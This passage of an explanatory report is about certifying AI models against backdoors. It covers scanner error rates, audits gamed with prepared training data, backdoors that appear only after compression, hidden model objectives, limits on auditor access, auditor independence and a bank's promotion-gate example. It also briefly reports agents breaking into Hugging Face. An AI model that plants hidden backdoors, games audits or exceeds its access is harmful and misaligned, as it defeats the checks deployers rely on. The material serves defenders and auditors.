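The error rates let a deployer calculate how much a clean scan should reassure it. If *p* is the probability of a backdoor before the scan, *d* the scanner's detection rate and *a* its false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

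Suppose a deployer starts by assuming a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor. This figure is a guess, since nobody knows what share of released models contain backdoors. A clean result from the scanner in the table lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If the attacker used a less familiar kind of backdoor that the scanner finds 20% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 0.8%. A certificate should therefore give a separate detection rate for each kind of backdoor.

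### Over 99% in the audit, under 30% in use

A certificate can mislead even when every calculation behind it is correct. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, USENIX Security) demonstrated this with audits that use zero-knowledge proofs to keep a model secret.

In the main example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor sends the insurer a set of past claims with the right answers. The insurer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, and then proves that the committed model gets enough of the claims right. Customers can later check that the insurer still uses the same model.

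The audit is weak because the insurer sees the test claims before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues built training data that made a model accurate on those claims and unreliable on others. They didn't tamper with the training process, so a proof of honest training would also have passed. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. In another, the model denied nearly every new claim, although its denial rate on the audit data looked normal.

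The gap comes from what the proof covers. For a model *h* and an audit set *S* of *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the proof concerns the measured error:

ℓ̂(*h*) = (number of examples in *S* where *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) / *n*

A customer cares about the true error, ℓ(*h*), which is the probability that the model gets a new example wrong. The measured error is a good estimate of the true error if the auditor chose the test examples independently of the model, but it may be uninformative if the provider built the model to do well on those examples.

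Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable. The underlying cryptography was sound, but some papers didn't state when the provider would see the audit data, and others allowed audits on public datasets, which a provider could study in advance. The researchers also found that common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data failed to expose the attack.

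The strongest results came from decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network trained on employment data averaged 88.8% on the audit set but 69.8% on held-out data. The gap is serious, but this network would have failed an audit that required 95%. The researchers did not attack a language model.

Their repair changes the order of events. The provider commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh examples, and only then does the provider prove its score. To allow for chance, the auditor accepts a measured error up to δ above the target *t*. A model that meets the target will probably pass, and one whose true error exceeds *t* + 2δ will probably fail. The probability of a mistake in either case is at most

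2*e*^(−2*n*δ²)

With 10,000 test examples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than δ = 2 percentage points is at most about 0.07%. If the target error rate is 5% and the model passes, the deployer can be highly confident that the true rate is at most 9%, the target plus 2δ. Lowering that limit to 7% with the same confidence takes 40,000 examples. The auditor also needs new examples for each audit, because a provider that has seen the old ones can prepare for them.

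Deployers can apply the same principle to ordinary certificates by asking whether the developer fixed the weights before it saw the tests. A dated hash of the weights can help show this. But even the repaired method would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the audit examples.

### When the model changes

The certificate covers the files the examiner tested, not the different ones that fine-tuning produces. New training data can introduce poison. It can also make a weak backdoor more active, as it did in Hu and colleagues' agents.

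Compression also changes the files, storing each weight with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper machines. Most answers stay the same, but a scanner's error rates on full-size models may not apply to compressed ones. A dishonest trainer who expected customers to compress the model could try to plant a behaviour that appears only after compression. An examiner can cover both versions by testing each and listing both hashes on the certificate.

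Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, doesn't change the weights or their hash. The certificate's findings about the weights still hold, but its findings about behaviour may not, because the new prompt might accidentally contain a trigger or tell the model to use a tool it didn't have during the tests.

An update usually replaces the weights, and customers who rent a model over the internet may not know about it. Brundage and colleagues report that some companies have switched to compressed or weaker models without notice when their systems were overloaded, or changed a model while outsiders were evaluating it. Customers who rent a model can't detect such changes by hashing the weights, because they don't have the file. An early project called stampr-AI looks for changes in a hosted model's "fingerprint" instead.

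Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when an important condition changes. They base this on experience in other industries, not on experiments with models. They also acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new examination.

A certificate under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, covers a particular version and configuration of a product. Customers may therefore have to choose between installing a security patch and keeping a certified version with a known flaw. AI deployers will face the same choice whenever a developer fixes a weakness in a certified model.

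### What examiners get to see

In January 2026, most outside evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers. Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or access to the model's internals. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so evaluators can study its internals, but they often still lack the training data.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. Extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access for estimating unfairness between two groups. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer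 had substituted a false response for the model's real one. Access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit for detecting lies by four large language models.

None of these tasks involved searching for a backdoor, so the results don't show how much access such a search needs. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise closer to a backdoor search, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

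Developers can limit examiners in other ways. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced examinations by four outside organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could in many cases approve each team member and choose which employees the teams spoke to. One organisation, Apollo Research, would work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI could withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons.

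Examiners who work under such limits can still find honest mistakes. They are less likely to catch a developer that is hiding something, because the developer can influence where they look. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company they audit.

### Who pays, and who publishes

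Companies generally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives them a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues want the fee to be the same whatever the result, but recognise that an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

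Some professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could stay below those limits, because so few companies build the most advanced models. They call for research into other ways to pay for audits. Deployers could jointly hire the auditor, for example, though they would still need the developer to grant access.

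A certificate can be even less reliable when a company certifies its own product. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American regulators had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work on the regulators' behalf reported undue pressure from management.

How far a deployer can rely on a certificate also depends on who controls what the evaluator publishes. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential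 information and does not seek to approve full reports.

If a developer can keep failed examinations secret, it can go on hiring examiners until one passes the model. If each examiner has an 88% chance of finding a particular backdoor and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five misses it is 1 − 0.88^5, or about 47%. The deployer would see only the clean result. A public register that listed every examination before it began would expose this practice. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

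### Who bears the loss

An examiner has a stronger reason to be careful if it has to pay for mistakes in its certificates. But even a careful examiner can miss a backdoor, so a deployer that suffers a loss may struggle to show negligence. The deployer's claim would be easier to prove if the certificate listed a test that the examiner never ran. That is another reason to prefer precise statements over a general assurance that the model is secure.

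Contracts can also limit the examiner's liability. If a bank loses £20 million through a backdoor and the contract caps that liability at the examiner's £200,000 fee, the bank bears almost the whole loss. Before relying on a certificate, a deployer should check whether it would have any claim against the examiner, whose contract may be only with the developer.

Manufacturers can remain responsible for a certified product. Under the European Union's CE marking system, which covers products such as radio equipment, they accept legal responsibility if a product later proves unsafe, and regulators can order a recall. Brundage and colleagues support some legal protection for AI auditors who follow good practice, because fear of lawsuits could deter them from auditing, but they want that protection designed so that someone remains liable when a system causes harm.

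### False confidence

Windows 2000 earned a fairly high Common Criteria rating in 2002. The requirements behind the rating assumed a well-managed system whose users weren't hostile, so the rating was weak evidence that a computer exposed to attackers on the internet would be secure. A buyer who knew only the rating could easily have missed this.

Banks used the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device for protecting cryptographic keys. It passed the highest level of a US government security standard, and many in the industry took this to mean that nobody could hack it. In the early 2000s, researchers found attacks that used the device's own commands, without breaking into the hardware. An AI certificate could mislead deployers in the same way if an examiner tested the weights thoroughly but ignored the tools the model can use.

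Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, had passed its payment-card security audit before criminals stole data on about 130 million cards in 2008. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and said it had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. If a certification body treats every failure as evidence that the company had stopped following the rules, customers can't learn how often certified companies fail. Bodies that certify AI models should publish how many of the models they certify are later found to have backdoors, including models whose developers followed every rule.

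Even a mathematical guarantee can create false confidence. Some methods guarantee that a model's answer won't change if someone alters the input by less than a stated amount. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing these methods and that users may read too much into the word "guaranteed". Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for a similar problem, in which the public often believes that an audit rules out fraud although auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

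### The case for certificates

Most deployers can't examine a large model themselves. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff who evaluate the most advanced AI systems. If an examination cost £300,000 and 60 banks used the same model, they could share one examination for £5,000 each instead of paying a total of £18 million for separate ones. All 60 would then depend on the same examiner, but adding a second, independent examination would raise the cost to only £10,000 per bank.

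Certificates also give buyers a way to put pressure on developers. A single customer has little influence over how a large company keeps its training records, but a group of banks or a government could refuse to buy models without a certificate. Similar pressure has worked on a large scale for consumer products. Manufacturers put the mark of UL, a company that tests and certifies products, on 22 billion items a year, partly because retailers and insurers want evidence of safety. But Brundage and colleagues note that full participation in product testing has often required regulation.

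A register of certificates would make recalls easier. If someone found a backdoor, the issuer could withdraw the certificate, publish the hashes of the affected files and warn every registered user. Deployers could check their files against these hashes instead of relying on a model name that several versions might share. The register could also help examiners retest certified models when a better scanner became available.

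### A bank admits an open-weight model

A deployer can treat a certificate as one piece of evidence in a wider check. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate", a set of automated checks that every outside model must pass before it enters a trusted system. The gate allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review, and records the reasons.

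Suppose a bank wants an open-weight model to summarise customer complaints, and an engineer downloads one from a public hub. The gate first verifies the claims that come with it. Training claims cover the data, code, software, settings and hardware that produced the model. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, any embedded code, earlier scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs. Whoever made the claims should have signed them together with the file's hash.

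This copy is unsigned, and its format can run code when someone loads it. The gate scans the file and quarantines it, with a note that the bank needs a signed copy in a safer format. In a similar case described by Tan and colleagues, the organisation can also load the file in a sandbox and block it if it tries to contact an outside server or start unexpected programs.

The engineer then gets the developer's official release. The signature is valid, the format can't run code, and the hash matches the one on an examiner's certificate. A scan finds nothing. The training claims list the datasets, but the developer hasn't published the data, so the bank can't search it for poison. The bank's policy allows this gap for a model that writes summaries, but not for one that approves payments.

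Next, the bank restricts what the model can do. It can read complaints and write summaries, but it can't reach the internet, other customer records or the payment system. A backdoor that made it try to download a script would therefore fail, although one that made it leave certain complaints out of the summaries could still work. The bank also keeps a log of the model's activity.

Finally, the bank pins the version by storing its hash and loading only files that match. It accepts the model for summaries and refuses a request to use it for payments. If an engineer later wants a compressed version to save money, the new file has to go through the gate too, because the certificate doesn't cover it. The bank also needs to monitor the model after deployment, since Banerjee and Aarne point out that it may never be possible to be certain of a model's integrity.

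Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. In their four-page position paper, they plan to test it against a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They intend to measure how much the gate delays work, how often it flags harmless files and whether its quarantine notes help staff fix the problem.

They also plan to measure coverage, the share of steps in the test attacks that set off at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every unsigned file could score well without being able to tell a backdoored model from a harmless one. The false-alarm results will therefore matter as much as the coverage score, especially since many harmless open models are unsigned.
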